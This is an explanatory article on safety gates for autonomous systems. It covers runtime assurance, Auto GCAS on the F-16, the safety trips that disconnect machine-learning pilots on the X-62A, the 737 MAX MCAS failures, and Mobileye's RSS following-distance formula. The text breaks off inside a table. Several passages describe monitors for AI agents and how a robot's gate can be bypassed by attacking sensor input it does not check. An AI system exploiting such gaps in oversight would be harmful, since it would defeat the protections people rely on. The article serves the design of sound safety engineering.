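# Safety and policy gates as hard limits on the behaviour of autonomous systems

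## What a safety gate is, and what it means to guard the wrong boundary

A safety gate is a fixed check between a component that makes decisions and the world those decisions affect. The decision component may be a trained neural network, an optimiser or a person. It proposes an action, which the gate allows, blocks, alters or replaces. The interlock that keeps a lift's doors shut while it is moving is a gate, and so is automatic emergency braking in a car. A hard gate is one that the decision component cannot override. A soft gate only warns, or lets the operator dismiss the warning and carry on.

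The idea has many names because several fields arrived at it separately. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022), a tutorial for control engineers, lists nine, including "safety filtering", "sandboxing" and "conflict resolution". The tutorial itself uses "run time assurance", and its recurring example is the system that pulled an F-16 out of a dive in May 2016 after the student pilot passed out.

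### Why engineers put a simple check around a complex component

The usual way to make a machine safe is to verify it before anyone uses it. In commercial aviation, designers have to address any dangerous failure expected more often than about once in a billion flight hours. Hobbs and colleagues note that such a rigorous guarantee is often out of reach for a neural network, because the network is too complex and may keep changing.

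The decision component pursues the task, such as reaching a destination or winning a dogfight, while the gate only has to prevent a short list of bad outcomes. Because the gate treats the decision component as a black box, the safety argument gets no harder as that component grows, and engineers need not redo it each time they retrain the network. They might have to prove that a few hundred lines of checking code and a braking manoeuvre work correctly, for example, but they don't have to prove anything about the network's several billion learned parameters.

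Most gates have three parts. A monitor judges whether the proposed action would lead the system to break a limit. A fallback supplies the action to take instead, such as braking or levelling the wings. A rule decides when and how far the fallback takes over. Mathematically, the gate is a function that takes the current state x and the proposed command u_des, and returns the command u_act that the machine carries out. It must keep the system within its limits and, subject to that, should keep u_act as close to u_des as possible. The same structure has since spread beyond vehicles and robots. *From Refusal to Recovery* (2025) defines a guardrail for generative AI agents with these three parts.

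### The allowable set and the safe set

Everything then depends on what limit the monitor checks. Hobbs and colleagues begin with the allowable set, which contains every state that breaks no stated limit at this moment. If each limit is a function φᵢ that stays at zero or above while things are in order, the allowable set is

C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every i}.

One example is a pair of aircraft in formation that must never come within 30 metres of each other. A wingman at 31 metres is in the allowable set. But if the wingman is closing too fast to turn, climb or descend in time, a collision is already certain, although no limit has yet been broken.

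The safe set, C_S, is a subset of the allowable set that leaves out such states. It is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts inside it stays inside it: if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀. Forward invariance depends on both the machine and its controller. Whether a state is safe therefore depends on what the machine will do next and how hard it can brake, turn or climb, and a better fallback makes the safe set larger.

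A car driving straight at a wall illustrates the difference. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) and can brake at 8 m/s². Its stopping distance is v²/2a, which is 400/16, or 25 metres. If the brakes take effect half a second after the decision to brake, the car travels another 10 metres in that time, so it needs 35 metres to stop.

The obvious limit is that the car must not touch the wall. As a statement of what everyone wants, this is right. As the condition that triggers the gate, it is useless, since by the time the car breaks it the crash has happened. At 30 metres the car still satisfies it. If the gate orders full braking there, the brakes bite with 20 metres left and the car hits the wall at about 9 m/s, or 32 km/h. The limit that the gate should enforce is

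d ≥ v²/2a + vτ,

where d is the distance to the wall and τ is the delay. This one involves speed as well as distance.

Once the condition is met, the car can keep meeting it by braking fully. Under full braking, the distance to the wall shrinks at rate v, and so does the remaining stopping distance v²/2a, because the car is slowing down. The margin between the two therefore stays constant until the car stops, and the car then remains where it is.

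Engineers can write down the safe set for a car and a wall in advance as a formula, but for most machines they cannot, or can find only a small part of the set. The alternative is to simulate the fallback from the present state as the machine runs, and check that it breaks no limit and ends in a state the machine can maintain indefinitely. A car can end at a standstill, but an aeroplane cannot stop in mid-air, so its designers might use a circle that it can fly without hitting anything. Simulation handles changing surroundings better than a formula written in advance, but it depends on an accurate forecast, and forecasts become less accurate further into the future.

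### Switching, correcting and vetoing

The Simplex architecture, the oldest of the main designs, switches between an unverified controller and a trusted one. At each step, the gate computes the state that the unverified controller's proposed command would lead to. If that state is in the safe set, the gate lets the command through; otherwise, the trusted controller takes over.

The same car is now 36 metres from the wall, with a gate that checks ten times a second. The driving model proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². The car is still in the safe set because it needs 35 metres to stop and has 36. If it accelerated, by the next check it would have 34 metres left and, at its slightly higher speed, would need 35.6. The gate therefore rejects the command and brakes at once, and the car stops a metre short of the wall. Designers must also decide when the gate returns control to the driving model.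 Some gates return it as soon as the danger has passed, and others keep it until the manoeuvre is complete or a person resets the system.

The original Simplex design needs a fallback that engineers have already proved safe, which can be hard to build. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removes that requirement. A planner extends each proposed command into a complete escape plan, such as one that ends with a car parked at the roadside. If the gate finds that the plan keeps the system safe indefinitely, it stores the plan and carries out the first command. If the plan fails the check, or the check takes too long, the gate continues with the last plan that passed. As long as the system starts with a safe plan, it always has one stored, so it stays within its limits even when both the controller and the planner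 are faulty. In a simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, neural networks flying without the gate caused a collision, while with the gate the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

The same paper notes that a gate that rejects every new plan also satisfies its safety theorem, so a system that never moves can count as safe. It therefore also proves a property called transparency, meaning that the controller's command is carried out at every step if the controller, the planner and the gate are all good enough.

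A safety filter, in the narrower sense, makes a smaller correction. It picks the command nearest to the proposed one among those that would keep the system in the safe set. Many filters do this with control barrier functions, which limit how fast a system may approach the edge of the safe set. Hobbs and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated object accelerating towards a barrier. The Simplex gate jumped between full acceleration and full braking, while the filter eased off gradually and kept slightly further from the edge. Some designs fall between the two, such as the car filter described in *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies* (2026). It monitors how much room the car has left to stop and, below a threshold, blends the driving model's command with braking.

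Smaller corrections are not always safer. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) compared fallbacks for a robot whose load becomes dangerous near battery terminals, using the same monitor and margin for each. The corrections that stayed closest to the robot's own command left considerably more hazard, with no measurable gain in completed tasks. They tended to keep the load at the edge of the danger zone. Backing away from the terminals worked better and preserved far more task success than holding still.

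The remaining form is the veto. A shield, in the original computer-science sense, uses written rules about what may happen and in what order, together with a simplified model of the world. It either removes forbidden actions before the decision component chooses or corrects a forbidden choice afterwards. A simpler example is a policy rule that rejects any payment above a set amount. Vetoes suit settings in which doing nothing is harmless, which is not the case for a car moving at 20 m/s or a walking robot. *Physical AI*, a survey of learning robots by Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), points out that a walking robot may fall over if it is frozen mid-stride.

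### A gate can work as written and still be wrong

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a system meets its requirements, from validation, which checks whether it meets its users' needs. Hobbs and colleagues give the traditional short forms as "Did we build the system right?" and "Did we build the right system?"

A programmer could write a gate for the car that triggers when the distance to the wall reaches zero, prove that the code does this, and pass every test against the specification, and the car would still crash. This gate guards the wrong boundary because it enforces its limit exactly as written, but the limit does not separate harmful behaviour from harmless behaviour. More proof that the code meets its specification would not help. The safety theorem for Black-Box Simplex also depends on the boundary being right, since it guarantees that the system stays within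 its "admissible states" and takes those states as given.

Validation is the harder job, especially for autonomous systems. *The Safety of Autonomy* (2024) observes that these systems pursue objectives that people can define only partly or implicitly. A person asked to drive from York to London infers many requirements that nobody mentioned. A gate's designers have to state some of those requirements explicitly, and they have no complete list to check their limits against.

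There are at least six ways to get a boundary wrong. For the car they look like this:

- The quantity measured: the gate watches distance alone, when the danger depends on distance and speed together.
- The threshold: the gate brakes at 25 metres, when the delay makes 35 necessary.
- The assumptions: the gate counts on dry-road braking of 8 m/s², and the road is wet.
- The priority among rules: a rule against crossing the lane marking outranks the rule against hitting a pedestrian.
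- The fallback: the gate stops the car, and the car is on a railway crossing.
- Actions that never pass through the gate: the gate checks the driving model's commands, while a remote operator's commands go straight to the wheels.

These errors interact. If the wet road halves the available braking to 4 m/s², the stopping distance, including the delay, rises from 35 metres to 60, so a false assumption makes a correct threshold dangerous. Designers often respond by limiting the places, times and conditions in which the system may run. This operating domain is then another limit that something has to enforce. It is also hard to judge the choice of quantity separately from the choice of threshold. In the battery-recycling experiments, three ways of measuring the hazard gave markedly different results at small fixed margins, but similar results once the researchers tried each over its own range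 of margins.

Even when every rule is sensible, it can be unclear which should take priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to leave its permitted airspace. With a separate gate for each danger, the system may avoid the ground first and cross the airspace boundary while doing so. They say only that whether this is acceptable depends on the scenario, and I don't see how the designers of either gate could settle that alone.

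Attackers can exploit gaps in what a gate checks. Gao and colleagues discuss gates that check a robot's plan before it starts to move. An attacker can leave the plan alone and disturb the robot's movements, which the gate does not check, by placing a misleading image in front of its camera. A gate that checks every movement has a related weakness. A robot can stay within all its force and speed limits while carrying a cup to a place an attacker chose, because no limit applies to the destination.

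### False and missed interventions

A gate can err either by intervening when the proposed action was acceptable (a false intervention) or by letting through an action it should have stopped (a missed intervention). These are Type I and Type II errors, respectively, with "no danger" as the null hypothesis.

For a given monitor, reducing one kind of error tends to increase the other. The monitor turns uncertain evidence into a number, and the designer picks the value at which the gate acts. If the car cannot tell whether the road is wet, a gate that always allows 60 metres for stopping will brake needlessly when the road is dry, and one that always allows 35 metres will brake too late when it is wet.

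*StepSafe* (2026), which presents a monitor for AI agents, measures the trade-off between allowing harmless work and stopping violations. Changing the training reward so that the monitor let harmless steps continue more readily raised the score for harmless work allowed through from 80.0 to 84.3, but it also raised the rate of missed violations from 27.6 to 32.4. A better monitor can improve both figures. Both versions of StepSafe did better on each measure than a rival system, StepGuard, which scored 78.5 and 32.7.

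Some false interventions come from the fallback rather than from uncertainty. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) reviews three designs that check whether the fallback would still work, which is different from checking whether the proposed action is safe. Suppose the wall were a parked van and the driving model planned a lane change around it. A gate whose only fallback is to brake in a straight line would intervene at 35 metres, even if the lane change would clear the van comfortably. One of the three designs, gatekeeper, reduces the problem by searching for the latest moment at which the system could still switch to the fallback. It can therefore approve a plan to pass the van and be ready to brake afterwards. Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the controller alone in every state where a simpler method, model predictive shielding, does so, and it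 may do so in others.

The acceptable rate of false interventions depends on the harm each kind of error does. Hobbs and colleagues observe that the error to avoid with a lift door is failing to detect a person in the doorway, and that a needless stop matters less because there are usually stairs. On a combat aircraft, a needless manoeuvre interrupts the mission, so the acceptable rate is very low. False alarms also make operators trust the gate less, and an operator who switches it off loses all its protection.

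Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026), in *RESCUE*, put figures on this for simulated robot arms, where the intervention was to stop and start the task again. Their break-even rule can be put simply. If a share p of attempts would fail, stopping pays only while the false-alarm rate stays below

p/(1 − p) × (average saving per failure) / (cost per false alarm).

The saving is an average over all failures, including those the monitor misses. For example, if one attempt in ten fails and a false alarm loses five times what an early stop saves, the limit on false alarms is about 2.2%. If failures are rarer, at one attempt in a hundred, the limit drops to 0.2%.

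In the experiments, the tolerable false-alarm rate was only 2.0 to 3.3%, even for an ideal detector that spotted every failure immediately. The robot did worse with one real monitor, tuned to a nominal 5% rate, than with no monitor. These percentages should not be applied to cars or aircraft, because every failure in the study was a task that ran out of time after 220 simulated steps, so a missed intervention wasted at most the rest of one short attempt. Where a missed intervention can kill someone, preventing a failure is worth far more, so far more false alarms are tolerable.

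The study also shows that an alarm's usefulness depends on the fallback it triggers. In one set of 66 failed attempts, only 14 passed through a point from which carrying on had a reasonable chance of success. When the robot could also let go, back off and try again, the number rose to 34. In other conditions, the same manoeuvre made matters worse.

### When a gate is the wrong tool

Hobbs and colleagues are enthusiastic about run time assurance but advise against it in several situations. If a simple controller can do the job, engineers should use that. A gate adds no worthwhile benefit if ordinary simulation and testing give enough confidence, or if the main controller can be exhaustively verified. It may also be a needless complication if the system is not critical to safety or to its mission. The case for a gate is strongest when failure would be serious, only a complex controller can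 perform the task, and conventional methods cannot certify that controller.

The reason for this advice is that a gate makes a system more expensive and more complicated, gives certifiers more to examine, and adds hardware and software that can themselves fail. Where security is a concern, it also gives attackers another target. A gate also doesn't justify using a bad decision component, since run time assurance is intended to add to whatever confidence people already have in the main controller.

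The guarantees also hold only while the real machine stays close enough to the model from which engineers derived them. Designers can allow for bounded errors, such as a range of possible braking strengths, but this shrinks the safe set and causes more false interventions. It is harder to allow for a fault that the gate shares with the component it supervises. Gao and colleagues note that both may depend on the same power, memory, scheduling and estimate of the machine's position. If the car's only distance sensor reads 60 metres when the wall is 30 metres away, neither the driving model nor the gate will brake when it should.

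## Fighter aircraft: automatic ground avoidance and the limits around AI pilots

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, stops fighter pilots from flying undamaged aircraft into the ground. Such crashes happen when a pilot passes out in a hard turn, loses track of which way is up or concentrates too long on a target. They cause 75% of F-16 fatalities, according to *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL). AFRL developed the system with NASA and the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, over nearly three decades, and it entered service on the F-16 in 2014.

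In automatic ground avoidance, a human pilot makes the decisions and a computer acts as the gate. On the X-62A, an experimental F-16, a learned model flies the aircraft and a human pilot is part of the fallback.

### From prediction to pull-up

Throughout a flight, Auto GCAS computes the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery manoeuvre at that moment. A jet diving towards a hillside on a practice attack may be in no danger, because a pull-up would still carry it over the top with room to spare. The system keeps the aircraft in the safe set by simulating whether the recovery would still work, so it doesn't need a formula for that set.

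The system then compares this path with a stored map of ground heights. It uses the aircraft's position from the navigation equipment to look up the terrain below each point on the path, then adds a safety buffer. The system does not interfere while the path clears the buffered terrain. Two arrowheads on the head-up display move towards each other as the margin shrinks, so an alert pilot can see a takeover coming. Thuloweit explains in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the autopilot takes control at the instant the predicted path touches the terrain profile.

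The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5g (five times the force of gravity). An F-16 can use this one manoeuvre everywhere because its engine is powerful enough for a steep climb. A single manoeuvre is also easier for engineers to verify in advance, and F-16 pilots recognise it from their training. Transport and light aircraft climb less well, but they can turn tightly at their lower speeds. *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the FAA VAIL Project's guide to open-source versions of the technology, therefore describes versions for these aircraft that choose between at least three manoeuvres: climbing straight ahead, to the left or to the right.

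Once the aircraft is on a path that clears the terrain, the autopilot hands control back to the pilot. The pilot can interrupt the manoeuvre, start it by hand or switch the system off. Auto GCAS is therefore a soft gate, but unlike a warning, which relies on the pilot to respond, it acts unless the pilot stops it.

### Why the system waits until the last moment

A rough calculation shows why a fixed height would make a poor trigger. Suppose the aircraft pulls up along an arc of a circle at a constant speed v. Gravity takes up about 1g of the 5g pull, leaving 4g to bend the path upwards. The radius of the arc is then v²/(4g), and an aircraft diving at an angle γ loses this much height before it levels out:

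h = v²/(4g) × (1 − cos γ).

At 200 m/s (about 390 knots), an aircraft loses roughly 140 metres of height pulling out of a 30° dive and roughly 510 metres pulling out of a 60° dive. If it has to roll upright first, it loses another 173 metres for each second of rolling in the steeper dive. A trigger height that was safe for the steep dive would activate the system constantly during low flying, while one that suited the shallow dive would activate it too late in the steep one.

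*Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) points out that earlier attempts to define a nuisance used distance above the ground. The Auto GCAS designers used time instead. They defined the "time available" as zero at the point where a recovery would just scrape the ground, and then had to find out how early a takeover could begin before pilots objected.

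In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various speeds, dive angles, bank angles and g loads, and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. After each run they rated the timing, the aggressiveness of the recovery and their anxiety. The anxiety rating helped the researchers tell whether the pilots had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. The researchers used these results to set a threshold of 1.5 seconds. Hobbs and colleagues explain that the designers do not count an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it begins with less time available than that, because an aware pilot would already have acted.

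That leaves a narrow window, which Lyons and colleagues call the "nuisance budget". If the autopilot acts with more than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, pilots will regard it as a false intervention, and if it acts after that time runs out, the aircraft hits the ground. Any error in the aircraft's position, the terrain map or the predicted path has to fit within this window. Pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller buffers, which gives less protection.

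### Avoiding collisions comes third

The designers of the collision avoidance system ranked doing no harm first among its requirements, not impeding the mission second, and avoiding collisions third. The ranking matters when the system lacks good information or when a recovery would itself be dangerous.

"Do no harm" covers both faults in Auto GCAS and situations where using it would be dangerous. If the inertial navigation system failed, for example, Auto GCAS might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Separate monitors therefore check the equipment that Auto GCAS relies on, and the system becomes inactive if they find a fault. It is also inactive during aerial refuelling, and when the aircraft is flying too slowly or at too steep an angle to the airflow for a safe recovery.

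Under the second requirement, the system does not activate during landings. It must also alert the pilot when a recovery starts and ends. Because of this ranking, the designers deliberately accepted that the system will sometimes fail to intervene, such as when a pilot passes out while the navigation system is faulty.

They had a practical reason to accept that cost. Pilots could turn the system off, and one pilot told researchers during its development that a single false fly-up, a pull-up with no collision imminent, would probably lead pilots to do so.

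Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California and found that they trusted Auto GCAS mainly because it avoided false alarms. The pilots wanted any takeover to be late and forceful. They also valued the system's demonstrated reliability, the arrowheads on the display and the familiar manoeuvre. They were experienced and had worked with the system, so pilots in an ordinary squadron may not share their views.

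Pilots can also trust Auto GCAS too much. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots might fly more aggressively if they believed it would always save them, and that the arrowheads could help them do so by showing how much margin remained. The system is designed on the assumption that pilots fly as they did before they had it.

### The May 2016 rescue

On 5 May 2016, a trainee on an international F-16 course in Arizona passed out during a turn at nearly 9g and more than 400 knots. The aircraft went into a dive and dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds.

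His instructor, watching from another F-16, radioed "two recover" as the trainee passed 12,500 feet, and again at 11,000 and 9,000 feet. In the cockpit, an automatic voice called "altitude" just before the aircraft passed 11,000 feet, then "pull up" at around 8,000 feet. Auto GCAS took over at about the time of the instructor's third call. It rolled the aircraft upright, pulled up and, according to Hobbs and colleagues, completed the recovery less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

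The trainee told Thuloweit that he woke to his instructor's voice, was confused for a second, saw the ground approaching and pulled back on the stick. Auto GCAS had already begun its manoeuvre and he added to the pull, so he may deserve some credit for the last part of the recovery. But a second of confusion is most of the 1.5-second window, and without Auto GCAS he would also have had to roll the aircraft upright before pulling up could help.

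The episode also shows why the Air Force wanted more than a warning. The cockpit voice and the instructor both gave the right instruction, but for most of the dive the pilot was unconscious and could not follow it.

### Aircraft saved and false fly-ups

Published counts of Auto GCAS rescues differ by one aircraft. AFRL credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither count is dated, so one may be older than the other. An earlier AFRL count was 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the most recent save in July 2020. The U.S. Air Force's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) reports that the Air Force is still expanding and upgrading the system but gives no new total.

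Counting saves takes some judgement, because nobody can repeat the same dive without the system to see whether the pilot recovers. Crashes are easier to count. The FAA VAIL Project reports that F-16s with Auto GCAS had gone more than eight years without a crash of this type. The often-quoted figure of 98% is the share of past ground collisions that the designers expected the system to prevent, so it does not measure performance in service.

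False fly-ups are harder to assess because none of the accounts cited here gives their rate in service. The U.S. Air Force's *Keeping the warfighter safe* records that testers carried out more than 2,000 automatic recoveries in 2010, and that engineers later adjusted the path predictions, altitude buffers and recoveries, partly to reduce nuisance activations. Thuloweit adds that the test squadron was still testing fixes for problems that had come up in the field. The crash record is some indirect evidence that false fly-ups are not frequent. If they were, pilots would probably have switched the system off, and ground collisions would then have returned.

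Auto GCAS cannot prevent mid-air collisions, because its map contains only terrain. The Air Force had been losing an average of one F-16 a year to such collisions. AFRL and its partners built a combined system to prevent both ground and mid-air collisions and flight-tested it successfully in 2017, but its introduction stalled because there was no suitable data link. To avoid each other automatically, two aircraft have to exchange their positions and speeds over a fast, encrypted connection.

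### The X-62A's safety trips

The X-62A, also called VISTA, is a two-seat F-16 modified to imitate the handling of other aircraft. The US Air Force Test Pilot School has flown it for more than two decades. In late 2022, the school and DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, began letting machine-learning agents fly it. The dogfighting agents had learned in simulation, through billions of practice runs that rewarded good moves.

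A system of "safety trips" dating from the late 1990s monitors more than 200 limits. According to The Air Current, an aviation news publication, when the aircraft approaches a limit, a trip disconnects the experimental controller, stabilises the aircraft and transfers control to a human safety pilot. The agent cannot override a trip, which makes it a hard gate. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that the experience can be "disconcerting", because the situation seems to keep getting worse for a moment before it slowly improves.

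The limits work because they are tighter than those of an ordinary F-16. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues (2022) explain in *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control System* that the X-62A confines experiments to part of the range of flight conditions that the airframe can handle. This margin gives the safety pilot room to recover. When a limit is tripped, the aircraft also returns to normal F-16 handling, which is familiar to the pilot taking over.

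The trips protect the aircraft from its own movements, but a dogfight adds the risk of hitting another aircraft. In September 2023, the X-62A flew against an F-16 with a human pilot. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the jets came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, which seems likely for two jets flying nose to nose, they would have covered the remaining distance in 1.1 seconds, and a safety pilot would have had to act well before then.

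Training rules deal with this danger by limiting how pilots may fight, typically by setting a minimum distance between aircraft and a minimum altitude. Breaking Defense's *In a 'world first,' DARPA project demonstrates AI dogfighting in real jet* (2024) reports that the project team wrote safety requirements into the agents' software and that, according to a DARPA video, the X-62A never violated human norms for safe flight. Because this compliance depends on the agent itself, it protects people only as long as the agent behaves as expected.

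The early simulations show why such rules have to be explicit. The agents consistently beat human pilots in these simulations, which had no rule against overloading the airframe. The team added structural limits before the live flights, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*. The team also began with defensive flying and gradually moved to attacks, so that the pilots could watch an agent in easier situations first.

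A stronger design would put a second gate between the agent and the trips. Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues analysed a proposed flight test in which a learned controller would bring a jet into formation with a crewed aircraft. A safety filter would correct any command that risked a collision or took the jet out of its permitted area. The safety trips would back up the filter, and the safety pilot would be the last protection. In an earlier formation test on the X-62A, an automatic air collision system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot was mainly responsible for avoiding a collision. Engineers can use such recordings to look for false interventions before they let a gate act.

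### How the trips made rapid changes possible

Kohler reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software across 21 test flights. The safety case rested mainly on the trips, which stayed the same while the agents changed. Gray told The Air Current that all the flight tests counted as "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying.

In December 2022, two programmes flew their agents on 12 flights in just over two weeks. Both sets of agents faced simulated aircraft, one fighting at long range and the other practising dogfights. Engineers could switch between agents in minutes, and could update an agent with data from one flight and fly it again within hours. An official told AFRL that the design of the safety trips was key to this. While preparing for the dogfights, the team sometimes loaded new agents from laptops beside the aircraft or even after take-off.

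DARPA (2023) reported no major problems in the first live flights but found differences from the simulated results, which made the flights useful. Because the gate did not depend on those simulations, the team could discover such differences in the air without relying on the agent to handle them safely.

In February 2026, Lockheed Martin announced that its own agent had flown the X-62A in missile-evasion tests under a project called Have Remy. Students at the Test Pilot School defined the scenario, helped to shape the agent's training and flew with it through more than 100 test points, which are planned conditions to fly and record. The project also tested software that checks whether an agent behaves in the air as it did in simulation. Lockheed Martin described the results as "robust sim-to-real transfer", but the statement quoted by The Aviationist, a military aviation website, gives no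 figure for how often the agent would have escaped a missile.

Two more projects followed in April 2026. In one, an agent used live infrared sensor data to intercept a T-38 jet 27 times over eight flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Edwards AFB upgrades X-62 VISTA into open autonomy testbed*. Kohler's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* reports that the other tested an outside supplier's agent, along with "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous vehicles within limits their users set. Such rules could cover mission-specific limits as well as those that protect the airframe.

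### What the flights leave open about the agents

During the dogfights, the test pilots never had to use the switch that disconnects the agent. This is encouraging, but it reflects the performance of the whole system, including safety trips that can disconnect an agent automatically. The published accounts do not include the number of trips in the AI flights, so we cannot tell how often the agents stayed within the limits unaided and how often the gate stopped them.

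The number of flights is also small. Even if a single unchanging agent had flown 21 times without a serious failure, the result would still be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate of up to 13% per flight. The X-62A's agents were revised rapidly, which made the programme productive but also means that the flights of one version provide little evidence about the reliability of the next. By comparison, Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues cite an estimate that traditional verification of an autonomous controller might take hundreds of billions of hours of testing.

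The public results also do not establish how well the agents fight. Officials withheld the outcomes of the 2023 dogfights on national security grounds. Colonel James Valpiani, then the school's commandant, told reporters in 2024 that there was no route to flight certification for an aircraft controlled by machine learning. DARPA (2026) reports that in July 2026, when an agent was flying an F-16 converted from the ordinary fleet, he still saw "many hard questions" about the performance and trustworthiness of combat AI. A pilot in that aircraft can switch between human and AI control.

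The fallback is the hardest part to carry over to an uncrewed aircraft. After a safety trip on the X-62A, a person takes the controls. The Air Force wants to use what it learns for drones that fly alongside crewed fighters. On a drone, the same 200 limits could still disconnect the agent, but another automatic system would then have to fly the aircraft. Engineers would need to show that this system could take over safely from any state in which a trip might leave the drone, possibly with another aircraft 2,000 feet away.

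### The Boeing 737 MAX and MCAS

The Boeing 737 MAX airliner shows what can happen when an automatic correction lacks the protections that Auto GCAS prioritises. Its Manoeuvring Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down when the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, became too large. Boeing added MCAS to give the aircraft acceptable handling near a stall, so it was not a safety gate in the full sense, but it had a monitor, a threshold and an automatic response, and it could act against the pilot's commands. MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors at a time.

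On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report that the left sensor was reading about 21 degrees too high because it had been miscalibrated during an earlier repair. MCAS pushed the nose down, the captain raised it again, and the cycle repeated more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The committee concluded that MCAS was vulnerable to a false reading because it relied on one sensor. It also found that Boeing had made incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond, and that the manuals and training gave crews no guidance on MCAS.

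A second 737 MAX, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157 people. Ethiopia's investigators found that MCAS had again acted on false readings from one sensor. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed, but argued that the Ethiopian report gave too little attention to the crew's actions. The two bodies also disagreed about why the sensor had failed.

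Auto GCAS could also kill a pilot if it acted on bad data, so it does not act when its monitors find a fault. The original MCAS did not compare the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, and it could activate again after the pilot had corrected it. In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration approved a redesigned version that compares both sensors and stays inactive if their readings differ by too much. It activates only once each time the angle of attack becomes too large, and the pilots can always overcome it by pulling back on the control column.

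## A following-distance rule for driverless cars

Unlike the mapped terrain that Auto GCAS has to avoid, other vehicles move, and their drivers may brake or swerve without warning. A driverless car's gate therefore needs assumptions about what those drivers will do. Mobileye, a company that makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), in which such assumptions are expressed as numbers and are used to calculate how much room the car must keep.

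*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) presented Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) as an alternative to proving safety by mileage. Human drivers have roughly one fatal accident per million hours, and the paper assumes society will want machines to be a thousand times safer. Showing that would take about 30 billion miles, and the count would restart whenever engineers changed the planning software. RSS avoids this by treating the planner as a black box.

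RSS aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash. It cannot guarantee that the car will never be in one, because a car in the middle lane of a motorway cannot escape if its neighbours swerve into it. Only not driving would rule that out. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, under which drivers may make reasonable assumptions about each other. RSS turns five common-sense rules into mathematics: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take right of way that others have not given, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

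### Deriving the minimum gap

The first of these rules sets the following distance between two cars in the same lane, the rear one travelling at speed v_r and the front one at v_f. In the worst case that RSS allows for, the front car suddenly brakes at its maximum rate, b_f, while the rear car keeps accelerating at rate a for a response time ρ. The rear car then brakes at a rate of at least b_r until it stops.

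During the response time, the rear car travels v_rρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v_r + aρ. It then needs (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r to stop. The front car travels v_f²/2b_f before it stops, which gives the rear car that much extra room. The minimum gap is therefore

d_min = v_rρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)²/2b_r − v_f²/2b_f,

or zero if the result is negative. This is the stopping distance from the earlier example of the car and the wall, except that the wall now moves away before it comes to rest.

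Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 1 second and then brakes at 4 m/s², and the front car brakes at 8 m/s². The rear car covers 21 metres before it starts to brake, reaching 22 m/s, and another 60.5 metres while braking. The front car stops in 25 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 21 + 60.5 − 25 = 56.5 metres, and a rear car that starts with exactly this gap stops just as it reaches the front car's bumper.

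### What the car must do when the gap is too small

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous once the gap falls below the minimum, and the rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may do anything except accelerate at a rate above a. After that, it must brake at b_r or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. A stationary car must not set off while the gap is too small.

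The proof works by induction. Before any collision, there must be a first moment when the gap becomes too small. The gap then equals d_min, and the formula guarantees that a car which responds properly from that point can stop in time. Either the gap becomes safe again or the car comes to rest, and the same argument applies to the next dangerous moment. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) reports a computer-checked proof that the rule is safe and optimal for cars following one another, and a way to turn the verified model into Python code that keeps its guarantees.

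RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance, and a situation on a multi-lane road is dangerous only if two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. On such a road the car can work out its proper response to each neighbour separately and obey the strictest limit, which keeps the computation manageable in heavy traffic.

### The same cars under different assumptions

The minimum gap depends heavily on the assumed values. The table repeats the example with one assumption changed at a time. The last column gives the maximum number of cars that could pass a point in an hour if each were 5 metres long and kept exactly the minimum gap at 20 m/s.

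| Assumption | Minimum gap | Gap in time | Cars per lane per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original values | 56.5 m | 2.8 s | 1,170 |
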